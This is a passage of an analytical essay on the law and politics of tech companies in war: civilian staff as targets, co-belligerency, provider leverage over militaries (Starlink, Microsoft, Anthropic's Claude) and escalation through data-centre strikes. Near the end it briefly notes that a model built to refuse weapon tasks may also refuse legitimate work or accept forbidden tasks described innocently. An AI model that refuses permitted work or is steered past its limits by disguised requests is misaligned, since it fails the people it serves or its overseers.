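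The law is less settled for states outside the treaty. The United States disputes that customary law contains the same ban, and the International Committee of the Red Cross has not claimed that customary law forbids such reprisals altogether. But customary law still sets strict conditions. Only the victim state may carry out a reprisal, and only against the state responsible. It must first demand that the violations stop, try other means and give a warning that leaves time to comply. The reprisal must be proportionate, and a very senior official must authorise it.

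Even under those looser rules, Ukraine would have found its response hard to justify. It was the victim, it struck the country responsible and its president endorsed the response, but it would also have had to show that Russia's strikes were unlawful and that Ukraine had demanded an end to them, given a warning and tried other remedies. Only 15 days passed between the attack of 23 September and the fire at Sasovo, although Ukraine had protested for years about Russian strikes on its infrastructure.

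Many Ukrainians would answer that protests had not worked. Andriy Kovalenko, a former head of Ukraine's official centre for countering disinformation, wrote "Two can play that game" a few hours after the first Yandex strike. If the purpose was to make Russia stop, the strike failed. Russia announced new strikes on data centres three days later, and on 7 December it said it had hit an Ukrtelecom data centre in Kharkiv, according to Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Data Center Providing Services to Ukrainian Forces* (2026). Russia may have attacked less often in between because of the Yandex strikes, but there is no full public count of attacks to confirm this.

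## When a company, its staff or its home state becomes part of the war

Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened 18 technology companies in March 2026, telling employees to evacuate immediately and people within a kilometre to find safety, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026). The threat grouped each company with its staff and buildings, which the law treats separately. People who call a technology company a belligerent may mean any of four things, each of which can be true without the others: that the company is a party to the conflict, that its staff have lost their protection from attack, that the enemy may lawfully bomb its property, or that its home state has entered the war.

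A company cannot be a party to a war between states, because only states can, with narrow exceptions for international organisations and national liberation movements. *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations* (Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Red Cross and the Geneva Academy, adds that a company could in principle become a party to a war involving a non-state armed group. It would have to be organised enough to carry out sustained violence and make its members follow the basic rules of war. A private army might meet that test, but a cloud company would fall far short. SpaceX therefore could not have become a belligerent, though Musk may have had good moral or political reasons to fear that it would be "complicit" in a Ukrainian attack on Crimea.

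The enemy may lawfully attack a company's building or equipment only if that particular object is a military objective. Whether it is one usually depends on how armed forces use it, as with the Gulf data centres.

### When staff lose their protection

No treaty defines direct participation in hostilities, which costs company staff, like other civilians, their protection from attack. The Red Cross proposed a test in 2009, and an act must meet all three of its criteria:

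- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to hurt the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction among people and objects that the law protects.
- Direct causation: the act causes that harm in one step, or is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does.
- Link to the fighting, or "belligerent nexus": the act is designed to support one side by harming the other.

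The test does not bind states. Mačák (2023), in *Will the centre hold?*, notes that Norway's military manual uses similar criteria, while the United States and some other states prefer to judge each case in context.

A technician who restores an education ministry's email after a cyberattack does no military harm. Restoring a defense ministry's email may help officers plan attacks, but any harm to the enemy comes from what the officers do later, so the technician's work does not meet the requirement of direct causation. The Red Cross guidance excludes work that only builds up or maintains one side's capacity to fight from direct participation. Workers in munitions factories behind the lines keep their protection for the same reason, and repairing email is further from the fighting than making shells. The cybersecurity newsletter Pwn All The Things, in *No, Tech Companies and Cybersecurity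 Firms Aren't Close to Becoming Direct Participants*, reaches the same conclusion about engineers who store Ukrainian military data for Amazon or Microsoft.

Experts disagree more about a worker who blocks enemy intrusions. Greipl and colleagues think the answer depends on what she is defending. In their view, sharing threat information to protect a civilian system is not direct participation, but sharing it to protect a military objective might be. They warn companies that employees who defend military networks could lose their protection from attack. Pwn All The Things considers this risk remote, arguing that ordinary defensive work causes no specifically military harm, even on an army's networks. On this view, employees would lose protection only if their company did something like wiretap Russian military communications or send target coordinates to Ukrainian forces.

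The newsletter's argument about harm is weak, because the Red Cross guidance counts clearing enemy mines as military harm, and throwing an intruder out of a command network during a battle has a similar effect. But the newsletter's conclusion is right for most defensive work, because someone who installs security software or sends out a malware signature is usually not taking part in any particular operation. A minority of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, held that even maintaining the passive defences of military systems is direct participation, since strengthening one army weakens the other. Mačák rejects this because the same logic would make munitions workers targets.

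The Microsoft staff who remotely switched on a protective setting across Ukrainian government computers therefore almost certainly kept their protection from attack. An engineer who expelled Russian military hackers from the railways' networks while trains were carrying weapons to the front would be less certain to keep it. Defenders often cannot tell whether an intruder is criminal or military, so it is hard to show that the defenders meant to harm one side in a war. An engineer who knew that the hackers were Russian military could not rely on that argument.

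An engineer who tunes a targeting model for a particular operation runs a much greater risk of losing her protection from attack. If she adjusts the software tonight to pick out missile launchers that aircraft will bomb in the morning, her work is part of one planned attack. The Red Cross guidance lists identifying targets and analysing tactical intelligence for attacking forces as examples of direct participation. If she instead spends a year improving how well the model recognises launchers in general, she is closer to a weapons designer and keeps her protection.

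Many real jobs fall between these two. Völkerrechtsblog argues that a Palantir engineer who helps operate Maven during the campaign against Iran may be participating directly, even if she doesn't know which strikes will follow. It compares her to someone who trains fighters for a planned attack without knowing when or where it will happen. This argument stretches the guidance, which requires a concrete tactical operation. A campaign can last months and include thousands of strikes, so if contributing to the campaign were enough, there would be little difference between joining an operation and helping the war effort.

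Even on this broader reading, most of Palantir's employees remain protected, including those who build its general AI infrastructure. The same should be true of the Anthropic staff who train Claude, since they cannot see the military's prompts or change a model the military already has.

Michael Schmitt would put more weight on how critical a person's work is to the use of violence. He has argued that on this basis the Iranian nuclear scientists whom Israel targeted in 2025 may have been direct participants. Most experts disagree, because the guidance says that being indispensable is not enough. Schmitt has a point that some work matters far more to an army than other work, but his test would endanger AI researchers, since an enemy could call almost any leading specialist critical and attack them far from any military operation.

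A civilian engineer does not directly participate in hostilities merely by sitting in a military operations centre or repairing a screen there. She does take part in an attack if she confirms the position of a launcher and passes it to a drone crew. Palantir sends civilian engineers to work closely with the people who use its software, so one person might do both the repair and the targeting work in the same hour. Even an engineer who only does repairs may be killed, because the centre itself is almost certainly a military objective and the rule of proportionality may not prevent an attack on it.

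It can be hard to tell when a civilian has stopped taking part in hostilities and regained protection from attack. If a cyber operation takes effect after a delay, many experts think the civilian regains protection once she no longer controls how it unfolds. Critics call this a revolving door, because someone could take part every day and regain protection every evening. The Red Cross accepts that result because a civilian who has stopped taking part poses no military threat at that moment.

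Taking part in hostilities also exposes civilians to prosecution. International humanitarian law does not forbid adults to do so, but an enemy that captures them can try them under its own law for acts that a soldier could lawfully commit. Greipl and colleagues recommend that states bring people who work close to the fighting into the armed forces, or at least warn them of the risks. Enlisting would protect an engineer from prosecution for lawful acts of war, but the enemy could then attack her even when she was off duty.

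### When support makes a state a party

A state can become a party to a war without fighting in it. *Identifying co-parties to armed conflict in international law*, a study by Wentker, Jackson and Hill-Cawthorne (2024) for the British think tank Chatham House, sets out two criteria for becoming a co-belligerent, which it calls a co-party. The state's own conduct must be directly connected to the hostilities, and the state must cooperate or coordinate with another party against a common enemy. It must know what its help is for, but it does not have to want to be a party. The enemy's opinion does not decide the matter either, so Russia's claim in 2022 that the United States was participating directly in the war in Ukraine did not make the United States a party.

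Giving money, weapons or general training does not meet these criteria, because the harm comes only when someone uses them. Grignon (2022), in *Co-belligerency or when does a State become a party*, likewise concluded that sending arms to Ukraine did not make the senders co-belligerents. A state can meet the criteria by flying another state's troops to the front line, refuelling its combat aircraft on a specific mission, or locating and verifying a particular target for it. Routine intelligence-sharing is not enough. By analogy, a government that lends an ally cloud storage is providing general supplies, while one that runs software to find targets for the ally's next strike may be joining the war.

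States have not been consistent about whether letting others use their territory makes them parties to a war. In 2003 the United States regarded Kuwait and Qatar as co-parties in its war against Iraq, partly because they let it launch attacks from their territory. Germany and Italy also let US-led forces use their territory, but other states did not generally treat them as parties. Wentker and colleagues distinguish between letting aircraft pass through and providing a launchpad for specific attacks. They add that a state does not become a party if others use its territory without involving it. Reporting on the archive of phone calls that Unit 8200 stored in the Netherlands did not indicate that the Dutch government was involved, so by that standard the location of the servers would not have made the Netherlands a party.

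Scholars also disagree about whether help with cyber defence can make a state a party to a war. Müller and Harnisch (2023), in *With a little help from my friends?*, argue that help with purely defensive operations cannot, because it only denies the attacker a gain. Wentker and colleagues, however, think that intelligence that lets an ally disrupt a specific enemy targeting operation can have a direct connection to hostilities. Their position is more convincing, since stopping an enemy's attack can matter as much in a battle as launching one. But most of the cyber help that Ukraine received, such as training, security software and general warnings about malware, would not have such a connection.

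Becoming a party does not in itself break the law or give the enemy a right to attack. The United Nations Charter allows a state to help the victim of an armed attack defend itself. If the United States had openly joined Ukraine's defence, Russia would have had no right under the Charter to use force against it in response. But US soldiers would have become lawful targets under international humanitarian law, which applies equally to both sides. (A breach of neutrality does not by itself make a state a party either.)

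### When a company's act counts as the state's

These criteria apply to what states do, and a company's conduct usually does not count as its home state's. The standard rules, the Articles on State Responsibility drafted by the UN's International Law Commission, hold a state responsible for the conduct of its own organs, of bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and of anyone acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. In a separate paper, Mačák argues that instructions, direction and control are three different standards, any of which is enough. Microsoft's conduct does not count as the US government's under any of these tests just because the company has its headquarters in the United States.

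Courts disagree about how much control a state must have over a private group to be responsible for its acts. The International Court of Justice requires effective control over the particular act, while the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted overall control of an organised armed group. Lawyers broadly agree that financing or equipping a group is not enough under either test. A year into the full-scale war, Müller and Harnisch found no evidence that the US or Ukrainian government had directed the technology companies' work in Ukraine closely enough to be responsible for it.

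Starlink is a good test case because foreign governments have paid for Ukraine's service and may also have directed it. Germany's payments do not make the country responsible for SpaceX's conduct or a party to the war.

The US government may have had more control, through the Pentagon's reported right to decide where in Ukraine the terminals would work. If the Pentagon tells SpaceX to switch on a particular area, SpaceX is acting on its instructions. Even so, providing coverage for months across a whole region looks more like general supply than participation in an attack. No president ordered SpaceX to extend coverage to Crimea in 2022 so that Ukrainian sea drones could reach the Russian fleet that night. Such an order would have made the case that the US took part much stronger, because the act would have been attributable to the United States and part of a specific attack that Washington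 was coordinating with Ukraine.

If the White House ordered the Starshield slowdown of October 2026, the United States was responsible for it. But the slowdown could not have made the United States Ukraine's co-belligerent, because it made fighting harder for Ukraine.

Hiring a company to act on the state's behalf is different from paying for a service that someone else uses. A legal analysis on the blog Opinio Juris argues that a company hired by a state for defensive cyber operations resembles an auxiliary force, and that its conduct therefore counts as the state's. Maddocks, writing in the *Virginia Journal of International Law*, explains that a state also remains responsible when it hands a governmental function, such as running a detention centre, to a private company. It is unclear how far that rule reaches in practice, and renting out servers is not obviously a governmental function.

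The responsible state may also be the company's customer rather than its home state. Ukraine authorised Microsoft's work on its computers, so if that work was attributable to any state, that state was most plausibly Ukraine, which was already at war. Attributing the work to Ukraine would affect who was responsible for any violation, but it would not bring the United States into the war.

### What the Red Cross asks of companies

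In 2023 the Red Cross urged companies to reduce these risks by monitoring how customers use their products in war, taking steps to "prevent or minimize" military use of civilian services, and warning employees of the dangers, according to The Record's *Red Cross says tech companies should protect civilians during conflicts*. The Red Cross also asked companies to separate, physically or technically, the data and communications systems they provide to armed forces from those that civilians use.

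In Just Security's *Digital Tech Companies in War*, Jonathan Horowitz, a Red Cross legal adviser writing in a personal capacity, says companies should train their decision-makers in the law and check which employees and properties could lose protection. He says they should also tell civilian customers about the danger of sharing a service with an army. A company that does only civilian work could tell the warring sides so, to avoid being attacked by mistake.

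Most of this is advice, because international humanitarian law does not, in principle, impose duties directly on companies. It does bind employees who act in connection with a war, and an employee who commits a war crime can face prosecution. States must do what they can to prevent violations by people under their authority, and could require companies to follow some of the Red Cross's advice. Greipl and colleagues say further study is needed on whether a warring state's duty to protect civilians from enemy attacks includes separating military from civilian networks.

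They also acknowledge that separation may be technically impossible, and that companies may resist it because of the expense. The cost is especially high for an army that relies on commercial providers for extra capacity in wartime. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it needs 1,000 servers in peacetime and 10,000 in war. On a shared cloud, it can rent 1,000 and take over spare machines when fighting starts. With a separate system, someone must buy the other 9,000 in advance and either leave them idle or let civilians use them until an emergency, then move those civilians off. Some separation has to be in place before a war begins, when the expense is hardest to justify.

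Armies also rent commercial clouds to get technology they lack. According to Just Security, Israel argues that large companies give it advanced chips and storage that state-owned data centres could not provide. This is a good reason to buy a company's technology, but not necessarily to run it in a data centre that also holds hospital records. A company could install the same chips at a dedicated military site if the customer paid for them and could wait for the installation.

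Technical separation is cheaper than physical separation but protects civilians less. Separate accounts and encryption may help an attacker disable a military customer without affecting a bank's data, but they don't protect the bank's servers if a missile hits the building. Fully separating military from civilian satellite internet would require another constellation, since even Starshield relies on the satellites that serve civilians.

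Monitoring customers conflicts with the privacy that cloud companies promise them, as in the case of Unit 8200. A company that identifies which of its buildings serve only civilians can also help an attacker work out which ones do not.

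## What gives providers leverage, and how states override it

International humanitarian law places few direct duties on companies, so limits on military use of their services depend mostly on whether the companies can make militaries accept those limits. The table compares seven cases. Most of its replacement times are rough estimates because militaries do not publish tests of how quickly they could replace a provider.

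| Service and customer | Time to replace it | Who could switch it off | What the provider could see | Did the home state back the limit? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink for Ukraine, 2022 | Probably months | SpaceX, within minutes | Terminals' location and speed | No known decision | Troops near Kherson reportedly lost service; SpaceX refused to extend coverage to Crimea |
| US satellite images for Ukraine, March 2025 | Unknown | The US government, which managed the accounts | Unclear | The home state imposed it | Ukraine lost access; Washington agreed within days to lift its wider pause in aid |
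| Starlink for Russian troops, February 2026 | Days, for slower substitutes | SpaceX, using Ukraine's whitelist | Location and speed, but not who held a terminal | No known objection | Russian units lost service, but some kept advancing |
| Starshield for Ukraine, October–December 2026 | Probably months | SpaceX; Washington's role is disputed | Location and speed | Disputed | Full service returned after about ten days; a new limit followed in November |
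| Microsoft's cloud for Israel's Unit 8200, 2025 | About four weeks to copy the archive at 40 gigabits per second | Microsoft | Billing and its own records, not the files | No known position | Microsoft disabled some services after the archive had apparently moved |
| Google's and Amazon's clouds for Israel | Probably months | The companies, at the risk of heavy penalties | Probably little beyond billing | No limit to back | No known suspension |
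| Claude for the US military, 2026 | Months | The Pentagon; Anthropic had no remote access | Almost nothing | No, the government punished the company for it | Military use continued into the war with Iran |

A service that is slow to replace gives its provider leverage only if the provider can withdraw it faster than the customer can switch. SpaceX can disconnect a terminal in minutes and Ukraine has no comparable network, so Ukraine would be without service for almost all of the time it took to find a replacement. Unit 8200 had seven weeks between the first press report and Microsoft's decision, which was longer than it needed to copy its archive. The Pentagon would have needed months to replace Claude, but the copies it already held kept working, and Hegseth allowed up to six months for the change.

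Leverage also depends on what the customer can do to the provider. Ukraine cannot regulate SpaceX or take away its American business. The US government could threaten both to compel Anthropic and to exclude it, and it excluded the company within days. But Anthropic also could not switch Claude off, so its case alone cannot show whether that or the government's power over it mattered more.

The Starshield case suggests that a provider can sometimes have leverage even over its home state. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* cites people familiar with the matter who said Musk himself decided to impose the October limits. *The Wall Street Journal* found that he ordered them personally and that Trump later called to ask him to lift them, according to YAC News' *Militaries' reliance on SpaceX leaves wartime communications in one company's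 hands* (2026). Reuters had earlier cited sources who traced the order to the White House. An official may have asked Musk to act, but the later reports make a White House order less likely than it seemed in mid-October. If Trump did have to ask, one reason may be that US forces also depend on SpaceX, but he may have called only because it was easier than issuing an order.

Ukraine's dependence has left it with little bargaining power. The November limit still applied over occupied territory on 2 December, according to Vivdych's *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (2026). Musk said he had restricted only Starlink, not Starshield. Asked who was responsible, Zelensky told the BBC, "Technically SpaceX, politically, I don't know." Ukraine also needs Washington's cooperation, because its contract with the US government for Starshield access expires in 2027 and it is urgently seeking talks on a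 new one, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026).

These cases became public mostly because something went wrong. If a company wins a limit during contract talks, or a government gets one removed, there may be no public record. The table is therefore better evidence of how leverage works than of how often providers have it.

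### Does war strengthen the provider or the state?

Losing a service does more harm in wartime, because an army in combat cannot take months to move its data or retrain its staff. This should give the provider more leverage. The Pentagon kept using Claude in the first months of the Iran war after formally judging it a security risk, and Israel's army had no alternative to commercial providers when its own computing capacity ran short in October 2023.

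War also gives governments a stronger argument for overriding a company. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation partly because it did not want judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict. But Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in August, the month after US forces resumed bombing Iran. Her ruling protected the company from punishment but gave it no control over how the military used Claude, since the Pentagon was still free to buy from another provider.

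The government was pressing Anthropic before the war began, which makes the war a less likely cause of their dispute. Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" term into contracts in January and delivered his ultimatum four days before the war. Officials may have been preparing for war by then, but a shortage during the fighting did not prompt their demand.

Both claims are partly right, but they apply to different customers. War gives a provider more leverage over a foreign army, which can do little to the company without help from its home state. Against its own government, a provider usually has more leverage before a war, when it can still decline to sell and officials have time to look for another supplier. Once fighting starts, the government has more reason to compel the provider, and executives have more reason to fear being blamed for soldiers' deaths. The evidence for this claim about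 home governments is thin, since it comes from one dispute between a frontier lab and its home state. War can also push a company strongly towards cooperating with a foreign government, as Microsoft's emergency help to Israel after 7 October shows.

Competition can weaken a provider's leverage in peace or war. By the time of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic was the last of its peers not supplying a new internal military network, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). Even if Anthropic refused the new terms, its rivals could still accept them.

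### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. The most relevant part here, Title I, requires companies to fill the government's priority orders before anyone else's. The government regularly uses such orders, including for software and IT services, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). For an AI company, a priority order would mean running the Pentagon's requests first, on the same model that other customers use.

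Title I also lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and he can allocate materials and services on whatever conditions he considers necessary. The government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but has otherwise barely used it. Hegseth was probably threatening Anthropic with these broader powers in February 2026, since the company was already willing to supply Claude and objected only to the terms.

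The legal strength of such an order would depend on what it demanded. If the government wanted Claude without the two contractual prohibitions, it could argue that it was buying the same model on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the prohibitions were part of the service and that it sold no version without them. The regulations generally let a company refuse a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein finds both sides' arguments plausible but thinks the Act's broad language about conditions may favour the government.

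Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would be harder to justify, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Courts have recently been sceptical when agencies claimed sweeping powers from ambiguous laws. The FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones are a partial precedent. A judge in New York refused one of these requests, although the FBI was relying on a law that gave it a much weaker basis for compulsion. Anthropic could also argue that training a model is expression protected by the First Amendment, a question American courts have not settled.

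In practice, the milder demand would have given the Pentagon most of what it wanted, though Claude's own refusals might still have hindered some tasks.

Rozenshtein warned that the threat could work without going to court, since a company facing criminal penalties for disobedience might settle. Anthropic refused anyway. Lawfare reported that by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favour of the supply-chain designation. The two measures rest on nearly opposite claims, because an order under the Act would have treated Claude as essential to national defence, while the designation treated it as a danger.

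President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on a gentler part of the Act. It used Title VII, which covers information-gathering, to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. The Trump administration later rescinded the order.

The US Defense Production Act does not allow the government to seize a data centre, because Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Ukraine cannot use the Act against SpaceX, but a US president could try to, since the Act's definition of national defence includes military assistance to other countries.

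These powers have a long history, but their future is uncertain. Most of them lapsed in October and November 2025 and were then due to expire again on 30 September 2026. In October the administration said it would use funding under the Act to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. That funding comes from a different title of the Act, so the announcement does not show that the power to compel contracts survived the deadline.

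A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would extend the Act by five years but let the president use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). This would stop a president from using Title I simply because he considered it useful for defence. It would protect providers little in wartime, when a president can easily declare an emergency.

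### Reserve fleets and priority computing

Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, airlines promise the US military aircraft and crews for emergencies, and in return they can compete for the military's peacetime business. The government last activated the fleet in 2021, to evacuate people from Afghanistan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force’s Commercial Reserve Fleet Moves Out of Pilot Phase*. An airline that joins has agreed in advance to give up seats it could sell, so the government does not have to persuade it during a crisis.

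The US Space Force modelled its Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve on the air fleet. According to Space Systems Command, the Space Force's acquisition arm, companies join voluntarily and sign contracts that set the terms for extra capacity in advance. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the first pilot contracts were worth only $1.1 million in total and that officials still had legal and bureaucratic problems to solve. Albon (2026) reported in *Space Force Picks Six Companies for Commercial Reserve Fleet* that the Space Force chose six companies for the reserve in October 2026, all of which track objects in orbit.

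The Space Force set up the reserve after SpaceX's 2022 dispute over paying for Ukraine's service, but as of late November it included no communications companies, YAC News reported. It also does not cover AI models or cloud computing. A company with no real competitor has little reason to join, because it can expect the military's business without promising anything in return. So the reserve may work best in markets with many willing suppliers, where the military needs it least.

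The US government has proposed something similar for computing. According to Defense One (2025), the administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* calls for a formal rule that would put the Pentagon ahead of other cloud customers in a national emergency, so that it could make full use of AI in a major conflict. Until Congress or a contract makes this priority binding on companies, the government has to rely on their cooperation or on the Defense Production Act, if Title I of the act is in force.

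Codifying access would mean deciding which customers lose capacity. Suppose, hypothetically, that a cloud company has 100,000 AI chips and has promised 95,000 of them to customers. If the Pentagon needs 20,000, the company can supply 5,000 idle chips but must take the other 15,000 from customers. Many of those customers will have signed long-term contracts, which the plan says are often necessary to get computing on this scale. Under its current cloud contract, the Pentagon can see how much capacity is idle each month, but that doesn't settle who should lose capacity when none is idle.

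During the 1990–91 Gulf War, the US government had trouble finding crews for its reserve ships and worried about disrupting airlines' profitable summer season. Diverting a cloud company's capacity to the military would raise similar problems. The company would need rules about which work to stop first, and staff with security clearances to move the military's work onto the freed machines. Priority access to chips would also not give the Pentagon a frontier lab's model to run on them.

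### Contracts, second suppliers and local copies

A no-suspension clause requires a provider to keep serving a customer or pay for refusing. Israel's contract with Google and Amazon reportedly contains such a clause and lets the government use any service the companies offer, so the clause would cover their AI tools as well as storage. Israeli courts can enforce it against data centres in Israel. A similar clause would help Ukraine much less, because SpaceX's satellites and most of its assets are beyond the reach of Ukrainian courts, and the US government could still order the company to stop serving Ukraine.

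The Pentagon's "any lawful use" term removes the provider's limits on how the military uses a model, but does not by itself require the company to renew a contract or supply the next model. Anthropic could in principle have accepted the term for an existing version of Claude and declined to sell the next one.

In the Starshield dispute, the terms are secret. Senators Shaheen and Coons complained that SpaceX had not explained the contractual basis for the restrictions or how far it could impose them on its own, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Ranking Member Shaheen, Senator Coons Demand Elon Musk Preserve Documents* (2026). They suggested that Congress might need to add legal safeguards. A guarantee of service is of limited use to troops if neither they nor the officials helping them know who must honour it.

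Hiring several suppliers makes the departure of any one less damaging, though it does not oblige any of them to stay. The Pentagon has done this for AI by signing agreements with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX for its classified networks. How much this helps depends on whether the military's software already works with the other models. If connecting and testing a substitute still takes three months, the military will go that long without a replacement.

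A second supplier from the same country gives a foreign customer little protection against that country's government. Ukraine could spread its data across Amazon, Microsoft and Google and still lose access to all three if the US government ordered them to stop serving it.

Of these arrangements, only a locally run model protects a customer against both the provider and the provider's home state. After the company hands over a copy or publishes the weights, it can't withdraw that copy remotely. The US military had this protection with Claude. But the customer has to supply its own chips and engineers, and it still needs the provider for new versions. Satellite internet has no equivalent, because it depends on a constellation of thousands of satellites, which a provider can't hand over as a copy.

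### What providers cannot see

A provider can enforce a limit only if it can tell when a customer has crossed it. What it can observe depends on the service, so the limits it can set are often crude. SpaceX knows where a terminal is and how fast it is moving, but not whether the drone carrying it is attacking a city or defending one. A speed limit therefore stops both Russian attack drones and Ukrainian interceptors unless someone tells the company which terminals to exempt.

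Cloud companies see even less of how customers use their services. Microsoft confirmed some of the facts about Unit 8200 from its own records, but only after journalists had told the company what to look for. A customer that holds the only encryption keys can prevent the provider from looking any more closely.

A frontier lab that runs a model on its own machines could see much more, because it can read the requests and answers. It can't read them when the model runs inside a classified network, as Claude has. Selling through another company's software further limits what the lab can see. If it sells through Palantir, for example, it may know that Palantir is a customer but not which unit is asking the questions, or why.

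A provider could not always tell how a military was using its model by reading the prompts. Suppose an intelligence officer asks a model to translate a recorded phone call and list every place the speakers mention. The request would look the same whether the officer was searching for a hostage or choosing a house to bomb. To tell the difference, the provider would need to know what happened next, which armies keep secret.

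A company can try to enforce a limit on use by building it into the product. The lab doesn't have to monitor a model that refuses to direct a weapon without human approval, but the model may also refuse legitimate work or accept a forbidden task that a user describes in innocent terms. An inspector with a security clearance could check the military's logs and report violations to the company without revealing the operation. Few militaries would welcome such inspections, and a company in Anthropic's position had no power to insist on them.

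Militaries have good reasons to run services on closed networks, which protect secrets and keep working if the provider withdraws. But closed networks also remove most of the provider's ability to detect misuse, so a military that becomes less dependent also escapes outside restraint. The provider's remaining option is to ask how its services are being used, but the Pentagon treated an Anthropic executive's question about an overseas operation as a reason to distrust the company, which gives other suppliers a reason not to ask.

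## How dependence on providers can widen or intensify a war

When a military keeps secret what it runs on rented machines, neither the provider nor the enemy knows what those machines are used for, and the enemy may bomb the wrong building as a result. Renting from civilian companies can make a war worse in other ways too. A war escalates when it spreads to new countries or becomes more destructive in those already fighting. Strategists call escalation inadvertent when a state takes a step for a limited military purpose and provokes a reaction it did not intend.

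The idea comes from the study of nuclear war. In his 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation*, Barry Posen argued that large conventional attacks on nuclear forces could lead the victim to use nuclear weapons. Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, complain that Posen and later writers rarely explain why a leader would choose to do so. The same criticism applies to arguments about data centres that leave out who would decide to escalate, and why.

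### Bringing in the host state

Providers build data centres wherever they find customers and cheap power and land, often far from their home country. If the home country goes to war, its enemy may find it easier to bomb a data centre in a small country near the enemy's own territory than one in Virginia. Such an attack would also be a use of force against the host country, which may fight back and ask its allies for help.

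Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres are the best example of how this dependence can widen a war, because they were attacks on the territory of the UAE and Bahrain as well as on a US company. But Iran was already retaliating against US bases and civilian infrastructure across the Middle East, so the war would almost certainly have reached both countries without Amazon, though the data centres gave Iran more targets there. Cook reported that the threat Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's security chief, made in November applied if the White House ordered new strikes on Iran, so Gulf governments could suffer for Washington's decision.

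A country that hosts data centres can also come under pressure without being attacked. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, consider Johor in Malaysia, where US and Chinese companies are building data centres next to Singapore's undersea cable hub. They find it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia directly, but in a regional war Beijing might press Malaysia to shut US companies out of their data centres, or try to restrict the flow of data to Singapore, which gives the US military logistical support. They also suggest that new AI data centres in southern Taiwan could give an invading army a reason to fight there as well as around Taipei, in the north.

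Customers' governments may also come to care about the security of the places that host their countries' computing. DIESL predicts this for places like the Nordics, because so much of other countries' business will run there as computing moves to cooler climates. The evidence so far suggests that attacks on providers inconvenience these countries without leading them to intervene. For example, the Yandex strikes disrupted apps in several Central Asian countries, but none of them joined the war.

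### Retaliation in kind

When one side bombs a data centre, the other side's leaders face public demands to respond, and they can cite the strike as proof that such targets are now acceptable. Under the law of war, an enemy's strike does not justify attacking civilian buildings, but the argument is persuasive in a speech. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex, which Zelensky called retaliation for Russia's attacks in Kyiv, followed this pattern.

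Ukraine might have attacked Yandex anyway, since it was already waging a wider campaign against the Russian economy. Zelensky's words and the timing suggest that Russia's strikes at least brought the decision forward.

Mutual retaliation sometimes ends when the side with more to lose gives up. DIESL thinks Russia was the more exposed side, yet it continued, possibly because much of the damage was already done. According to DIESL, the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* estimated that replacing Yandex's equipment would take about six months. A truce would therefore have brought little immediate relief. O'Brien expects data centres to become targets in conflicts short of war as well. If he is right, a strike on one could help start a war.

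### Guessing which building does the military work

An attacker who knows that an army uses a company's cloud, but not which of its data centres the army relies on, can leave them all alone or hit several. Suppose an army runs its targeting software in one of four commercial data centres outside a city. The enemy thinks each is equally likely to be the right one, and every strike destroys the building it hits.

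To have a 75 per cent chance of stopping the software, the enemy has to destroy three of the four buildings. On average, 2.25 of those three will have held only civilian work. The table also covers the case where the army keeps working copies in two buildings and the enemy has to destroy both.

| Buildings destroyed | One copy: chance of stopping the software | One copy: civilian buildings lost, on average | Two copies: chance of stopping the software | Two copies: civilian buildings lost, on average |
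|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 25% | 0.75 | 0% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 | 17% | 1 |
| 3 | 75% | 2.25 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 100% | 3 | 100% | 2 |

The second copy makes a small attack almost useless, since two strikes now succeed only one time in six. An enemy with few missiles may give up. An enemy that still wants a 75 per cent chance of success has to destroy all four buildings instead of three. Better intelligence would spare more civilians than either arrangement. An enemy that was 90 per cent sure which building to hit would have a 90 per cent chance of success with a single strike, and a 10 per cent risk of destroying a civilian site for nothing.

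A one-in-four chance that a data centre does military work would not make any of these strikes lawful, because an attacker must treat a building as civilian when in doubt. The mechanism therefore applies only to an attacker who ignores the law or becomes convinced that the building is military. Iran is the closest example, since its state television said the March strikes were meant to find out what the data centres did. But Iran also described its attacks as retaliation, and a government that wants to punish a company will hit several of its buildings even if it believes none of them does military work. Nobody outside Iran can tell which motive determined how many targets it struck.

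### Shared systems and nuclear escalation

Civilian and military work are entangled when they share a system and an attack on one would also harm the other. According to Privacy International's *The new space race is already a war race*, commercial satellite services often serve both uses from the start, because companies market them as a way to connect remote areas while also holding defence contracts.

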